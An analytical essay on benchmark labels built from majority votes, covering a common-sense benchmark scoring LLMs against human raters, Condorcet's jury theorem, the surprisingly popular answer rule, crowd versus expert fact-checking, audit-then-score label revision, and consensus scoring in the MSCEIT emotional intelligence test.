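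Models that judged each statement on its content would be very unlikely to mirror each other so closely. The simplest explanation is that Flan-T5-Small almost always gives one answer, while Falcon-7B and Qwen2-0.5B almost always give the other. Falcon-7B must be answering yes, because otherwise most people would have rejected nearly three quarters of the statements classified as facts. Its score of 66.3% is therefore close to what a model would score by always answering yes. About two thirds of the labels must be "agree", so most raters rejected roughly 1,500 statements.

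This estimate could be off by a point or so, but anyone can get an exact count from the public ratings. A model can score about 66% without any knowledge of what people think, so the usable scale runs from there to 100%. GPT-5 covers a little over a quarter of that range and Mixtral-8x22B nearly half.

Seven of the 35 models score clearly below a program that always answers yes, including Claude 3 Sonnet at 61.5%. On statements of plain knowledge, Claude 3 Sonnet scored 63.4%, far below Falcon-7B's 76.3%, but on figures of speech it scored 64.0%, above Falcon-7B's 57.0%. People reject figures of speech more often, so a model that answers no too readily would show this pattern. Claude 3 Sonnet's low overall score therefore doesn't mean it knows less about people than a program that always answers yes.

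The same applies to human respondents. Whiting and Watts relied on people to declare that they were answering honestly, and a worker who clicked yes a hundred times would have received a low but unremarkable score. Designers could prevent this by including equal numbers of statements that people accept and reject, so that a constant answer would score 50%. They could also report accuracy separately for the "agree" and "disagree" labels.

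### Size, popularity and other tests

Larger models tended to score higher. Nguyen and colleagues compared 23 models from six families, using a regression that allowed for differences between families. A tenfold increase in the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training, was associated with an increase of 8.6 points in commonsensicality (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 13.4).

Part of this increase probably comes from small models that ignore the statement. Flan-T5-Small, the smallest model in the study, scores 34.2%, while the largest model in its family scores 80.4%. The researchers found the strongest relationship between size and score in this family. Falcon-7B and Qwen2-0.5B are also the smallest members of their families. A model gains many points when it starts responding to the statements instead of repeating one word, but this doesn't imply that further growth would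 bring similar gains.

In many cases, a bigger model scored lower than a smaller one. Flan-T5-XXL, with 11 billion parameters, slightly outscored Falcon-180B, which is about 16 times its size. Mistral-7B also outscored the larger Mixtral-8x7B, 80.4% to 76.4%.

LLaMA-2's results were even odder. The 7-billion-parameter version beat 33.2% of people, the 13-billion version beat almost nobody and the 70-billion version beat 7.1%. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that Meta trained the three versions differently, perhaps on different data. A tendency to answer no could also be involved. LLaMA-2-13B scored lower on facts (40.5%) than on figures of speech (54.5%), which is unusual, and so did Flan-T5-Small (28.0% and 43.7%).

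Commonsensicality did not correlate significantly with LMArena ratings across the 24 models compared. GPT-5, for example, had the highest rating of the 24 but came sixteenth of 35 for commonsensicality.

The researchers made a similar comparison with OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test of elementary science with answers fixed in advance, and again found no significant relationship. Claude 3 Sonnet got 91.8% of its questions right, about the same as the human figure of 91.7%. OLMo-7B got 22.2%, slightly worse than guessing among four options, yet it beat Claude 3 Sonnet on commonsensicality by 72.7% to 61.5%. OLMo-7B is unlikely to have the better grasp of everyday life. Asking models whether they agree seems to reward a tendency to agree, which a multiple-choice science test doesn't.

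### Why GPT-5 scored below the median person

GPT-5 was the newest model in the study, but its score of 75.7% was below the median person's. The obvious explanation is that it has less common sense than most people, in the sense of knowing and sharing what they believe. Its predictions partly support this, since it was wrong about the majority's answer on 20.4% of statements, or about 900. A respondent can have good reasons to disagree with most people, but those reasons don't excuse a wrong prediction of what most people think. Chance could have decided some of the close votes, but the labels were the same for every model, and Mixtral-8x22B was wrong on only 16%.

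GPT-5 did much better at predicting the majority than at agreeing with it, ranking eleventh of the 35 models for awareness and twenty-fifth for consensus. If it lacks common sense, that is mainly because it doesn't share people's beliefs.

Another possible explanation is that GPT-5 knew what most people thought and had good reason to disagree. It disagreed with the majority on 28.1% of statements, or about 1,240. Since its awareness score is 7.7 points higher than its consensus score, it must have correctly predicted the majority's answer on at least about 340 of these, more than a quarter.

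The scores can't show whether GPT-5 was right to disagree on those statements. If the raters had often been wrong about facts and GPT-5 had been right, it should have fallen behind most on factual statements. It did trail Mixtral-8x22B by more on facts (8.4 points) than on opinions (5.7 points). But for this to explain the gap, Mixtral-8x22B must have shared many of the raters' mistakes, which seems unlikely for statements like "A ball is round". Someone would have to check the disputed statements one by one to settle the matter.

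A third possibility is that GPT-5 dislikes aphorisms, which are often exaggerated or vague. The scores are enough to settle this. The table compares GPT-5 with two higher-scoring models and with Falcon-7B, which scores close to what a model would get by always answering yes.

| Kind of statement | Falcon-7B | GPT-5 | Flan-T5-XXL | Mixtral-8x22B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal language | 68.6 | 75.6 | 82.1 | 83.3 |
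| Figures of speech | 57.0 | 76.1 | 73.3 | 78.5 |
| Everyday experience | 69.3 | 74.7 | 81.9 | 83.0 |
| Abstract rules and ideas | 61.2 | 77.3 | 77.8 | 81.1 |
| Facts | 72.6 | 77.8 | 82.8 | 86.2 |
| Opinions | 62.7 | 74.5 | 79.0 | 80.2 |

GPT-5 did slightly better on figures of speech than on literal language, unlike most of the other models. On figures of speech, it even beat Flan-T5-XXL and led Falcon-7B by 19 points. It was weaker on plain statements about everyday life, where it led Falcon-7B by only 5.4 points.

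This suggests a different problem. GPT-5 may have read ordinary generalisations too strictly. People usually accept "People open a window when they feel hot" as a description of what people tend to do, but a careful reader can reject it because some people turn on a fan instead.

Nguyen and colleagues published explanations by GPT-4o in which this happened. When GPT-4o answered no to the statement about windows, it gave the reason that people might use air conditioning or that the air outside might be hot. When it answered no to "Starting a new job people do what is expected of them for that job", the reason was that this isn't true of everyone. It also gave these reasons when it had to reason before answering, so they weren't just excuses for an answer it had already given. GPT-4o could also answer yes to both statements, and the examples don't show how often it gave each answer. But it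 scored lower on everyday statements (74.0%) than on abstract ones (77.1%), the same unusual order as GPT-5.

If this explanation is right, GPT-5's score depends more on its interpretation of the question than on its knowledge. "Do you agree with this statement?" can mean "Is this generally so?" or "Do you endorse this exactly as written?" The raters apparently took it in the first sense. Someone who habitually qualifies what they say would lose points even if they knew what people do on a hot day.

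An experiment with the instructions supports the idea that interpretation matters. The researchers told three models that they were independent participants in an academic survey of commonsense beliefs and should ignore what the researchers might want to hear. GPT-4o's commonsensicality rose from 75.2% to 81.3%, above the median person and level with Mistral-Large. GPT-4's rose slightly, from 80.6% to 82.1%, but GPT-3.5's fell from 76.8% to 63.7%, below the estimated score for always answering yes.

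Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the models were probably answering for themselves rather than trying to please the user. They may be right, but GPT-4o had the same knowledge in both versions of the survey, so the results also show that a model's rank depends heavily on a few sentences of instruction. A gain of six points, similar to GPT-4o's, would take GPT-5 past the median person, but GPT-5 wasn't among the three models tested, so the study doesn't show whether it would have improved too.

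The scores rule out only one of the explanations, a dislike of aphorisms. Overly strict reading fits the overall pattern best, though GPT-5's errors in predicting the majority suggest that it also misjudges people to some extent. Running GPT-5 with the survey instructions would be an easy test. If its consensus score rose sharply on everyday statements but stayed about the same on figures of speech, strict reading would be the likely cause.

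### The age of the models and the labels

The published paper appeared in February 2026, but 34 of the 35 models it tested came out between October 2022 and June 2024. The other, GPT-5, came out in August 2025. The finding that most models fall below the median person therefore describes an earlier generation of AI and doesn't show where the models of late 2026 would rank.

Because the data and code are public, evaluating a new model is fairly easy. The model answers 8,814 yes-or-no questions, two for each statement, and no new human survey is needed. Given the experiment with GPT-4o, it would make sense to ask every question with and without the survey instructions, and to include in the ranking a baseline that always answers yes.

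The labels would still date from September 2022. Their age hardly matters for "A ball is round", but public opinion can change within a few years on statements such as "A low covid positivity rate should allow for restrictions to be loosened" and "Lizzie fletcher will be a effective leader" (Fletcher is a member of the US Congress). A newer model could lose points on these statements because its information about public opinion is more recent.

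## When the majority is wrong

Some consensus labels for factual items are false. If most raters think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, the consensus label for that claim is "yes", although the capital is Harrisburg. This is harmless in a benchmark of what people take for granted, because the label only records a belief. But designers also use votes as an inexpensive way to find correct answers. In that case, it matters how often the majority is right and whether anyone can tell when it is wrong.

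### Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual reason for trusting a majority on a factual question is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), it concerns a vote between two answers, one of which is correct regardless of how the vote goes. The theorem has two conditions:

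1. Competence: each voter has the same probability *p* of being right, and *p* is greater than 50%.
2. Independence: whether one voter is right has no statistical connection with whether the others are.

If both hold, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and the probability approaches 100%. For an odd number of voters *n*, it is

P(majority right) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

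where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*. Each term is the probability that exactly *k* voters are right, and the sum covers every case in which they outnumber the rest.

If 23 independent voters are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 69% of the time. Roughly that many people judged each statement in the common-sense study. The figure rises to about 84% with 101 such voters and more than 99% with 1,001. As the group grows, the share of correct votes tends to settle near 55%, so it is less likely to fall below half.

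The same arithmetic works against a group whose members are usually wrong. If each of the 101 voters is right only 45% of the time, the majority has about a 16% chance of being right, and adding voters lowers that chance further. The votes alone don't show whether the members are usually right or usually wrong. A vote of 56 to 45 for "yes" could easily come from competent voters when the answer is yes or from incompetent voters when it is no.

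### Shared misconceptions

Raters who answer alone can't influence one another, but their answers may still not be independent, because they can have a common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several possible causes, including shared evidence, language and concepts, and conditions such as noise or heat that impair everyone's judgement at once. For example, people all over the country have heard that Philadelphia is a large and historic city, and many draw the same wrong conclusion from this.

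Suppose, for example, that three quarters of the questions in a quiz are ordinary, and each person has a 65% chance of getting any one of them right. The other quarter are misleading, and each person has only a 25% chance. On average, each person is right 55% of the time, as in Condorcet's calculation. But the majority in a group of 101 will get nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so it will be right about 75% of the time instead of 84%, and so would the majority in a group of a million.

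A majority vote of 23 raters would already give the wrong answer to more than 99% of the misleading questions. Increasing the group to a million people only makes the false labels look more secure, because a 75% to 25% vote in a group that large leaves no doubt about what the population thinks.

In this example, the votes are independent within each type of question, but the competence condition fails because people do worse than a coin toss on the misleading questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a general dilemma. Making the votes independent requires considering questions with the same common causes separately, and some of those groups of questions will mislead most people. The encyclopedia therefore rejects the idea that a huge group is infallible, but accepts that larger groups can be more reliable under weaker assumptions.

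Asking raters how sure they are is a poor way to find the questions that the majority gets wrong, because people tend to be more confident in common answers, whether or not those answers are right. Koriat and Yehudai (2026), in *Inter-Item Differences in Metacognitive Judgments*, summarise experiments, mostly from their own laboratory, in which people chose between two answers and rated their confidence. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the popular answer was wrong. Greater confidence went with greater accuracy when the popular answer was right, but with lower accuracy when it was wrong.

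One explanation is that a question brings several clues to mind, and people choose the answer that most of the clues support and feel confident when the clues agree. Since people with similar backgrounds use mostly the same clues, an answer that feels certain to one person will probably appeal to others. The same pattern appears in beliefs and preferences that have no correct answer, which suggests that confidence reflects how stable a choice is rather than how accurate it is.

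The clues aren't shared equally on every question, though. Koriat and Yehudai reanalysed data from 36 people who had rated their feeling of knowing the answers to general-knowledge questions. On average, the strength of a person's feeling was weakly correlated with how many others felt the same way (0.22), but the correlation ranged from −0.41 to 0.90 on individual questions. It was highest for questions that brought a lot of information to mind, accurate or not. A high average confidence rating is therefore an unreliable warning that an answer may merely be familiar.

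### The surprisingly popular answer

Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a way to overrule a mistaken majority in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017). Each person answers the question and also predicts what percentage of the others will give each answer. The analyst selects the answer whose actual percentage is higher than the average prediction, which the researchers call the surprisingly popular answer.

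Their main example is the statement that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Only about a third of a group of MIT students correctly rejected it, according to RetailWire's report of McCoy's interview with Knowledge at Wharton. Students who said yes expected almost everyone to agree, and those who said no also expected most people to say yes, presumably because they knew how tempting the mistake was. "No" therefore received more votes than the group had predicted, so the rule selected it.

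In his doctoral thesis, McCoy (2018), in *Extracting more wisdom from the crowd*, gives a simplified model with numbers. If Philadelphia were the capital, about 95% of people would say so. Since it isn't, only 67% do. Everyone in the model knows these two percentages but not which of them applies, so each person's prediction is a weighted average of the two:

- A person who says yes is two-thirds sure that Philadelphia is the capital, and so expects (2/3 × 95%) + (1/3 × 67%), or about 86%, to say yes.
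- A person who says no is five-sixths sure that it isn't, and so expects (1/6 × 95%) + (5/6 × 67%), or about 71%, to say yes.

Two thirds of the group say yes, so the average prediction of the "yes" share is about 81%. The actual share is 67%, which makes "yes" less popular than predicted and "no" more popular.

The rule works in this model because an answer gets more votes when it is true than it would if it were false. People who aren't certain of the truth predict a vote somewhere between the two, so on average they underestimate the vote for the correct answer. McCoy proves this for any question with two possible answers, if the group is very large, its members reason perfectly from what they know, and some of them choose the wrong answer.

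A method that uses only votes and confidence can't do the same. In McCoy's model of another statement, that Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, the vote split and confidence levels are identical, but "yes" is correct. Any such method would treat the two statements alike and get one of them wrong. In the experiment, people on both sides of the Columbia question made roughly similar predictions, and the rule kept the majority's correct answer.

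The researchers tested the rule on 490 questions. Three groups judged statements about the 50 state capitals, and one group answered 80 general-knowledge questions. Dermatologists judged whether 80 skin lesions were benign or malignant. Art professionals and MIT students each estimated the prices of 90 artworks. Overall, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 210 questions where the researchers also asked about confidence, it made 21.1% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote.

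The majority failed on art prices for a different reason. Professionals knew that most artworks sell for less than $30,000, so each leaned towards a low price when unsure. That is sensible for one person, but a vote counts the same knowledge once for every voter. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had about a 30% chance of putting it above $30,000, while the majority had a 10% chance of doing so. The surprisingly popular rule needed only about a quarter of the votes to call a work expensive.

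These results probably overstate the benefit for an ordinary benchmark. Many of the statements about capitals named a state's most famous city, such as Chicago or Los Angeles, which invites a mistake the rule is good at correcting. The researchers had also chosen the general-knowledge questions so that the majority would be wrong on about half of them. Even so, the rule reduced errors on those questions by only 14%, compared with 48% on the capitals. For 81% of the general-knowledge questions, the average prediction from the Mechanical Turk workers who answered them was within ten points of an even split. If everyone predicts an even split, the surprisingly popular answer is the majority's answer.

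The rule also works only if a minority know the truth and realise that others don't. If the people who know about Harrisburg think everybody does, they will overestimate the "no" vote, and "no" may no longer do better than expected. McCoy also mentions the opposite problem, in which a small group's unusual beliefs can look like special knowledge. Suppose members of a secret sect believe the world will end tomorrow. Hardly anyone outside the sect would predict their votes, so their answer could become the surprisingly popular one.

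The common-sense survey also asks people for their own answer and a prediction, but its data can't support this rule. The prediction is only a yes or no on whether most people would agree, so a rater who expects 60% to agree gives the same answer as one who expects 99%. The share of "yes" predictions is therefore not a predicted percentage. For the statement that an accountant is good at mathematics and logic, 89% agreed and all the raters thought that most people would. Comparing 89% with 100% would make "disagree" appear surprisingly popular, even though every rater had predicted the majority correctly.

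A survey could make the prediction easier by asking for it in broad bands. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses data from Social Chemistry 101, a collection of everyday rules of behaviour. The dataset's raters estimated how many people would agree with each rule by choosing from five options, ranging from less than 1% to more than 90%. Such bands lose some detail but still distinguish a narrow majority from near-unanimity.

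The two surveys also use predictions for different purposes. Nguyen and colleagues use them to score the respondent and keep the majority's answer as the label whatever people predicted, while Prelec, Seung and McCoy use them to choose the answer. A benchmark that adopted the latter rule would no longer have consensus labels, because its labels would be meant to be true even when the majority disagreed.

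### Laypeople and experts on the same items

Another way to check a majority is to compare it with experts, which researchers have done most thoroughly for news. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) used 207 articles that Facebook's software had flagged for fact-checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article. 1,128 Americans recruited on Mechanical Turk each rated 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening sentence.

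Small, politically balanced groups of laypeople gave ratings close to those of the professional fact-checkers. When raters could see who had published the article, the average rating of 22 laypeople had a correlation of 0.66 with the average rating of the three fact-checkers. The fact-checkers' ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another.

The crowd's ratings were compared with the average of three experts, which contains less random variation than one expert's ratings and is easier to match, so this result doesn't quite mean that 22 laypeople did better than a fact-checker. A fourth fact-checker who agreed with the other three as much as they agreed among themselves would have had a correlation of about 0.72 with their average. The crowd came close to this without reading the articles, which is still impressive.

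Allen and colleagues also found that, given one article that most fact-checkers had called true and one that most hadn't, a crowd of 26 rated the true one higher 86% of the time. The figure was at least 90% for articles on which all three fact-checkers agreed, and between 74% and 78% for the others. The fact-checkers gave the same verdict on only 49.3% of the articles, and three different verdicts on 8.7%. Some of the crowd's apparent error is therefore disagreement among the experts.

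Godel, Sanderson and colleagues asked ordinary users to judge news in real time for *Moderating with the Mob* (2021). According to *Can ordinary users effectively fact check fake news in real time* (2021), a summary by CSMaP, the New York University centre behind the study, no simple way of combining the users' answers came close to the accuracy of professionals. The methods tested included taking the most common answer, as a bottom-up benchmark does. Machine learning improved the results, especially with answers from people who knew a lot about politics, but they were still less accurate than the professionals' judgements.

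The method of combining answers may explain some of the difference. Allen and colleagues averaged seven ratings from each person and used the fact-checkers' verdicts to choose the cut-off above which an article counted as true. A designer with no expert labels would have to guess the cut-off. Timing could matter too, since a crowd judging fresh news has less information to use. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media*, a 2025 review of crowd fact-checking, notes that laypeople often rely on checks that professionals have already published. In one type of collaborative system, laypeople were faster than experts only because they could look up the experts' work.

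Lay judgements of hate speech can also come close to an expert's. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) took the majority label from several crowd workers for each of 1,200 TikTok items. An expert who hadn't seen the crowd's labels then judged 120 of the items and agreed with the majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the workers had been unanimous. The expert also agreed with individual workers more than the workers agreed with one another, which suggests that taking the majority label cancelled out some of their mistakes. Because the study used only one expert, it can't show whether the expert or the majority was right on the about 14 items where they differed.

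A majority can't correct a mistake that most raters share. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowd workers and experts rated how empathic people's messages were, using 21 measures from professional frameworks. Agreement between the two groups was low, with a median of 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The crowd gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 measures. Adding more crowd workers would have made the averages more precise but no closer to the experts' ratings.

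The researchers suggest that crowd workers judged what the writer seemed to intend, while experts judged what the message expressed. Experts are the better source if the label means that a message follows a professional standard. If it means that an ordinary reader would find the message kind, the crowd's higher ratings may be correct, and the experts' training could even make them worse judges.

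A crowd may do badly because its members are careless or poorly trained, not because they lack expertise. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), subject experts, attentive non-experts and crowd workers labelled the same 20 texts using the same instructions. Ten were easy texts, on which language models agreed most, and ten were difficult ones, on which they agreed least. Experts and attentive non-experts agreed much more on the easy texts than on the difficult ones, while crowd workers agreed relatively little on either. The attentive non-experts also lacked specialist knowledge, so the crowd workers' low agreement on the easy texts probably came from a lack of care or training. A designer who sees low agreement should therefore check that the raters are attentive before paying for experts.

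### Expert labels that can change

Experts also make mistakes, especially when checking an answer takes hours. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in long AI-written research reports on topics in their own fields. About a quarter of the claims were hidden tests whose answers the researchers knew. They had made most of these by planting an error in a real sentence, for instance by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. Working alone, the specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly.

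In the final test set, 120 of the 143 hidden claims contained a planted error. Rejecting every claim would have been correct about 84% of the time, so the specialists were far too ready to accept what they read. They may be more accurate on ordinary claims, where errors are less common, but experts who miss errors are a poor source of labels for a test of whether AI systems can find them.

Huang and colleagues propose a method called audit-then-score, which treats every label as provisional:

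1. Experts label the claims and record their reasons.
2. An AI system judges the same claims. Wherever it disagrees with a label, it has to submit a different verdict with evidence.
3. An auditor, who may be an expert or another AI system, compares this evidence with the reasons for the existing label and keeps whichever verdict has the stronger support.
4. The researchers update the answer key, and only then score the AI system against it.

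They ran three rounds of audits with human experts and increasingly capable AI systems. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4% after the first audit, and to 90.9% after the third. The experts were selective about accepting the AI system's answers. In the first audit, the experts were initially right and the system wrong on about 16% of the hidden claims, and the experts kept their answer on more than four fifths of these. When they were wrong and the system was right, they changed their answer 80% of the time.

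On another 11.2% of the hidden claims, both the expert and the system were wrong, and the audit corrected none of these errors. Disagreement triggers an audit, so a shared mistake goes unnoticed until a better system gives a different verdict. The researchers recognise that repeated updates could fit the answer key to the habits of the AI systems that propose them. They plan for experts to review the key again whenever updates have changed more than 5% of the verdicts.

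The work took more than 400 hours of expert time, including the researchers' own. The first set of labels took about two thirds of the experts' effort on the test set, and the audits took less effort as fewer claims remained in dispute. The method is therefore most practical for a benchmark that already pays for expert labels.

A bottom-up benchmark can't use audit-then-score in the same way. Someone could challenge the label "yes" for Philadelphia with an official list of state capitals, but if the label records what most people think, only a better survey could overturn it.

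### Which items suit which labels

The right source depends on what would make an answer correct. Four items illustrate the differences:

| Item | Best source of the label | Use of a survey |
|---|---|---|
| A metal spoon left in hot soup gets hot. | Measurement | To find out whether people take the fact for granted |
| Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. | Official records | To find out how common the mistake is |
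| It is rude to arrive ten minutes early for dinner. | The people who share the custom | To supply the label |
| It is wrong to lie to spare a friend's feelings. | No undisputed source | To describe what a particular group thinks |

For the spoon, a measurement and a vote would almost certainly give the same label, so a vote is a reasonable shortcut. But they agree because people have everyday experience with hot objects, so their agreement is no reason to trust a vote on physical facts that few people encounter.

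If a benchmark tests whether models know the capital of Pennsylvania, its designer should use the official answer, even if most people say Philadelphia. TruthfulQA, an early benchmark that Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2022, tested whether language models repeated common mistakes of this kind. Consensus labels would have defeated its purpose by rewarding the models that did. If the benchmark is instead about people's beliefs, it is clearer to ask "Do most people think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania?" The majority's view determines the correct answer to that question, and a model can give it without endorsing the mistake. This wording also reduces the penalty that consensus labels impose on highly knowledgeable respondents.

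The people who share a custom are the best source on it, as in the dinner guest example. An etiquette expert may describe the custom well, but is out of date if everyone else's attitudes have changed. Galarnyk and colleagues likewise use the most common human answer as their reference point, reasoning that a norm is a majority consensus. They acknowledge that this hides differences between people.

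The surprisingly popular rule would be a bad choice for an item that asks whether it is rude to arrive early. Suppose 60% of a town's residents consider it rude, but on average they predict that 80% do. The rule would select "not rude", because 40% give that answer and only 20% were predicted to, even though most residents consider it rude. The rule overrules the majority on the assumption that some people know a fact that others have missed, and no such fact exists here.

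The lie is the hardest case. Philosophers disagree about whether moral judgements can be correct in the way factual ones can. If they can't, Condorcet's theorem doesn't apply, because it requires one answer to be right independently of the vote. If they can, a majority might be good evidence, but only if people are right about such questions more often than not. Nobody can check this without already knowing the moral answers. The majority vote of 101 independent people could be right 84% of the time or 16% of the time, and nobody could tell which from the votes alone. Consensus labels for such an item can only describe the opinion of a named group.

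## Scoring someone who knows more than the majority

Psychologists used consensus labels long before AI researchers did, mainly to test abilities that had no agreed correct answers. The best-known example is the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT), which measures how well people reason about emotions. In some of its 141 items, test-takers look at a photograph of a face and rate from 1 to 5 how much of an emotion, such as happiness, it shows. Its developers originally argued that the public's answers could serve as the answer key, but they gave up consensus scoring in the 2025 edition, the MSCEIT 2. Critics had warned that a consensus key might fail to identify people who understand emotions better than the majority. The same problem arises with AI models that know more than most people.

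### Proportion scoring and mode scoring

Barchard and Russell, in *Bias in consensus scoring, with examples from ability emotional intelligence tests* (2006), explain the two most common kinds of consensus scoring with an item about a face. Respondents say whether the person looks happy, sad, scared or angry. The credit for each answer depends on the norm group, meaning the people whose answers supply the key:

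| Answer | Share of the norm group | Credit under proportion scoring | Credit under mode scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 5% | 0.05 | 0 |
| Sad | 60% | 0.60 | 1 |
| Scared | 20% | 0.20 | 0 |
| Angry | 15% | 0.15 | 0 |

Proportion scoring gives each answer credit equal to the share of the norm group that chose it, so if 40% of the group chose an option, it scores 0.40. Mode scoring gives credit only to the most popular answer.

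The consensus score in the common-sense study is a form of mode scoring. A respondent who rejected "Eighty percent of success is showing up" got no credit, although nine of the 21 raters had rejected it too. Proportion scoring would have given 0.43 to that respondent and 0.57 to anyone who accepted the aphorism.

The original MSCEIT used proportion scoring. *Consensus scoring and empirical option weighting of performance-based Emotional Intelligence (EI) tests* (MacCann, Roberts and colleagues, 2004) tried five kinds of consensus scoring on 102 people's answers to two parts of the test, and found proportion and mode scoring the most promising.

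### The case for a consensus key

Legree, Psotka and colleagues (2005), in *Using Consensus Based Measurement to Assess Emotional Intelligence*, defend consensus keys for subjects that have no recognised experts or reference books. They imagine someone writing an English vocabulary test for American colonists before Noah Webster published his dictionaries. Surveying the colonists would have made more sense than asking professors at Oxford and Cambridge, who might have rejected American words such as "hickory" and "skunk".

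They also give a reason why a crowd might approximate experts where experts do exist. Much practical knowledge comes from experience. People with little experience make mistakes in different directions that tend to cancel out when a researcher averages many answers. Experts have seen more, so they agree with one another more closely, but their average answer may be much the same as the crowd's. A large group of moderately experienced people may even have met a wider range of situations than a few experts.

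Legree and colleagues expected only a moderate correlation when they first compared the two kinds of key, but it was high. They found similar results for three other tests:

| Test | Ordinary respondents | Experts | Correlation between keys | Correlation between resulting scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems facing supervisors | 193 | A small group | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Supervisory skills of senior enlisted soldiers | 1,891 | 88 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
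| MSCEIT | 2,112 | 21 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Military leadership | 355 cadets | 50 lieutenant colonels | 0.96 | Above 0.995 |

The leadership test is the best evidence that a consensus key can identify superior ability. The cadets had almost no army experience, yet the key made from their answers was nearly the same as the one made from the lieutenant colonels' answers. The lieutenant colonels still scored higher, averaging 0.82 against 0.73 for the top quarter of the cadets. This can happen when experts hold the same views as everyone else but apply them more consistently.

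Consensus scores can also predict outcomes outside the test. Legree and colleagues asked soldiers how much a driver should slow down in various conditions, such as light rain or after a family argument about money, and scored each soldier by how far their answers were from the group's average. Soldiers with better scores on this and a similar test had slightly fewer crashes, with correlations between −0.11 and −0.20. These correlations are weak, but few stable characteristics of drivers predict crashes any better.

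### What the agreement with experts shows

The 21 experts in the MSCEIT comparison were members of the International Society for Research on Emotions. Mayer, Salovey and colleagues, who developed the test, report in *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT V2.0* (2003) that these researchers chose many of the same answers as the public. The researchers also agreed with one another more than members of the public did, particularly where research gives clearer answers, as it does for emotions in faces. *Trait and Ability Emotional Intelligence and Its Impact on Sports Performance*, a study of athletes, reports that scores from the public's and the experts' keys correlate between 0.89 and 0.99 in the German version.

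The correlation of 0.98 is less impressive than it looks, because twenty-one people picked at random would also produce a key much like that of 2,112 people. Both groups would be estimating the same percentages. Adding up 141 items then hides most of the remaining differences. Fiori, Antonietti and colleagues (2014) compared the keys item by item in *What Is the Ability Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) Good for?* and found a correlation above 0.90 on 97 items, but a negative or near-zero correlation on 12.

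The choice of items may also have produced some of the agreement. In an earlier test by the same authors, the correlation between public and expert scoring was only 0.26. Fiori and colleagues suspect that the authors then changed the test to make the two scorings agree, perhaps lowering its quality. Items on which experts and the public disagree are also the most likely to reveal unusual ability, so removing them would raise agreement but make the test worse at detecting that ability.

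Webster's dictionary is also an imperfect comparison, because Americans made "skunk" an English word by using it, but observers can't make someone happy by agreeing that they look happy. Fiori and colleagues give the example of a fake smile, which only a small group of people can reliably spot. If most of the norm group thinks the smile is real, the few who recognize it as fake lose credit.

### Being right when the majority is wrong

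Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no items about facts, and the majority is right on 85 of them. A respondent who knows every answer matches the consensus key on only those 85 items and scores 85, while someone who copies the majority scores 100. If the key held the true answers instead, the first would score 100 and the second 85.

Respondents who know much less can also outscore the one who knows everything. Someone who is right on 77 of the 85 ordinary items and 4 of the 15 misleading ones answers 81 items correctly. On the other 11 misleading items, they share the majority's mistake, so their consensus score is 77 + 11 = 88.

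A score of 85 could therefore belong to a respondent who knows every answer, or to one who got 15 items wrong that the majority got right and also made all 15 of the majority's mistakes. The second respondent would have only 70 correct answers.

Proportion scoring reduces the penalty for knowing more but doesn't remove it. If 80% of people are right on each of the 85 ordinary items and 40% on each of the 15 misleading ones, a respondent who knows everything gets (85 × 0.80) + (15 × 0.40) = 74 points. Copying the majority earns 77, which is the highest possible score.

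Asking respondents to predict the majority's answers also helps, as in the common-sense study. A respondent who knows every fact and what most people believe would score 85% on consensus and 100% on awareness. Their commonsensicality would be √0.85, or about 92%, still below the 100% of someone who shares and predicts every mistake the majority makes.

Even when the most popular answer is right, proportion scoring gives the least weight to the hard items that could best separate the top respondents from the rest. Suppose only 10% of people know the answer to a question with four options, and everyone else guesses. The correct option gets about 32.5% of the answers and each wrong option 22.5%. The correct option would be the most popular in a large survey, but choosing it would score only 0.10 more than choosing a wrong one. On an easy item that 91% of people get right, with 3% choosing each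 wrong option, the difference is 0.88.

If an item is hard because one wrong answer is tempting, the survey may produce the wrong label. Designers may then drop the item because the experts object, or keep it and mark down people who know the right answer. Legree and colleagues accept a related limit for academic subjects, where surveying students about topics they haven't studied yet would reveal little.

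A test without usable hard items can't distinguish good respondents from excellent ones, and its scores bunch near the top. Fiori and colleagues found this pattern when 729 people in French-speaking Belgium took the MSCEIT. The test was most informative about people more than one standard deviation below average. People with average and high ability tended to give the same answers. On 43 of the 50 items about perceiving emotions in faces and pictures, the most common answer was that the emotion wasn't present at all.

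Fiori and colleagues used the experts' key, so the public's key can't be the only cause of the problem. But the two keys were so similar that switching keys could hardly have solved it. Fiori and colleagues recommend choosing items on which experts and the public disagree somewhat, and scoring them by the experts' answers.

### The advantage of the larger subgroup

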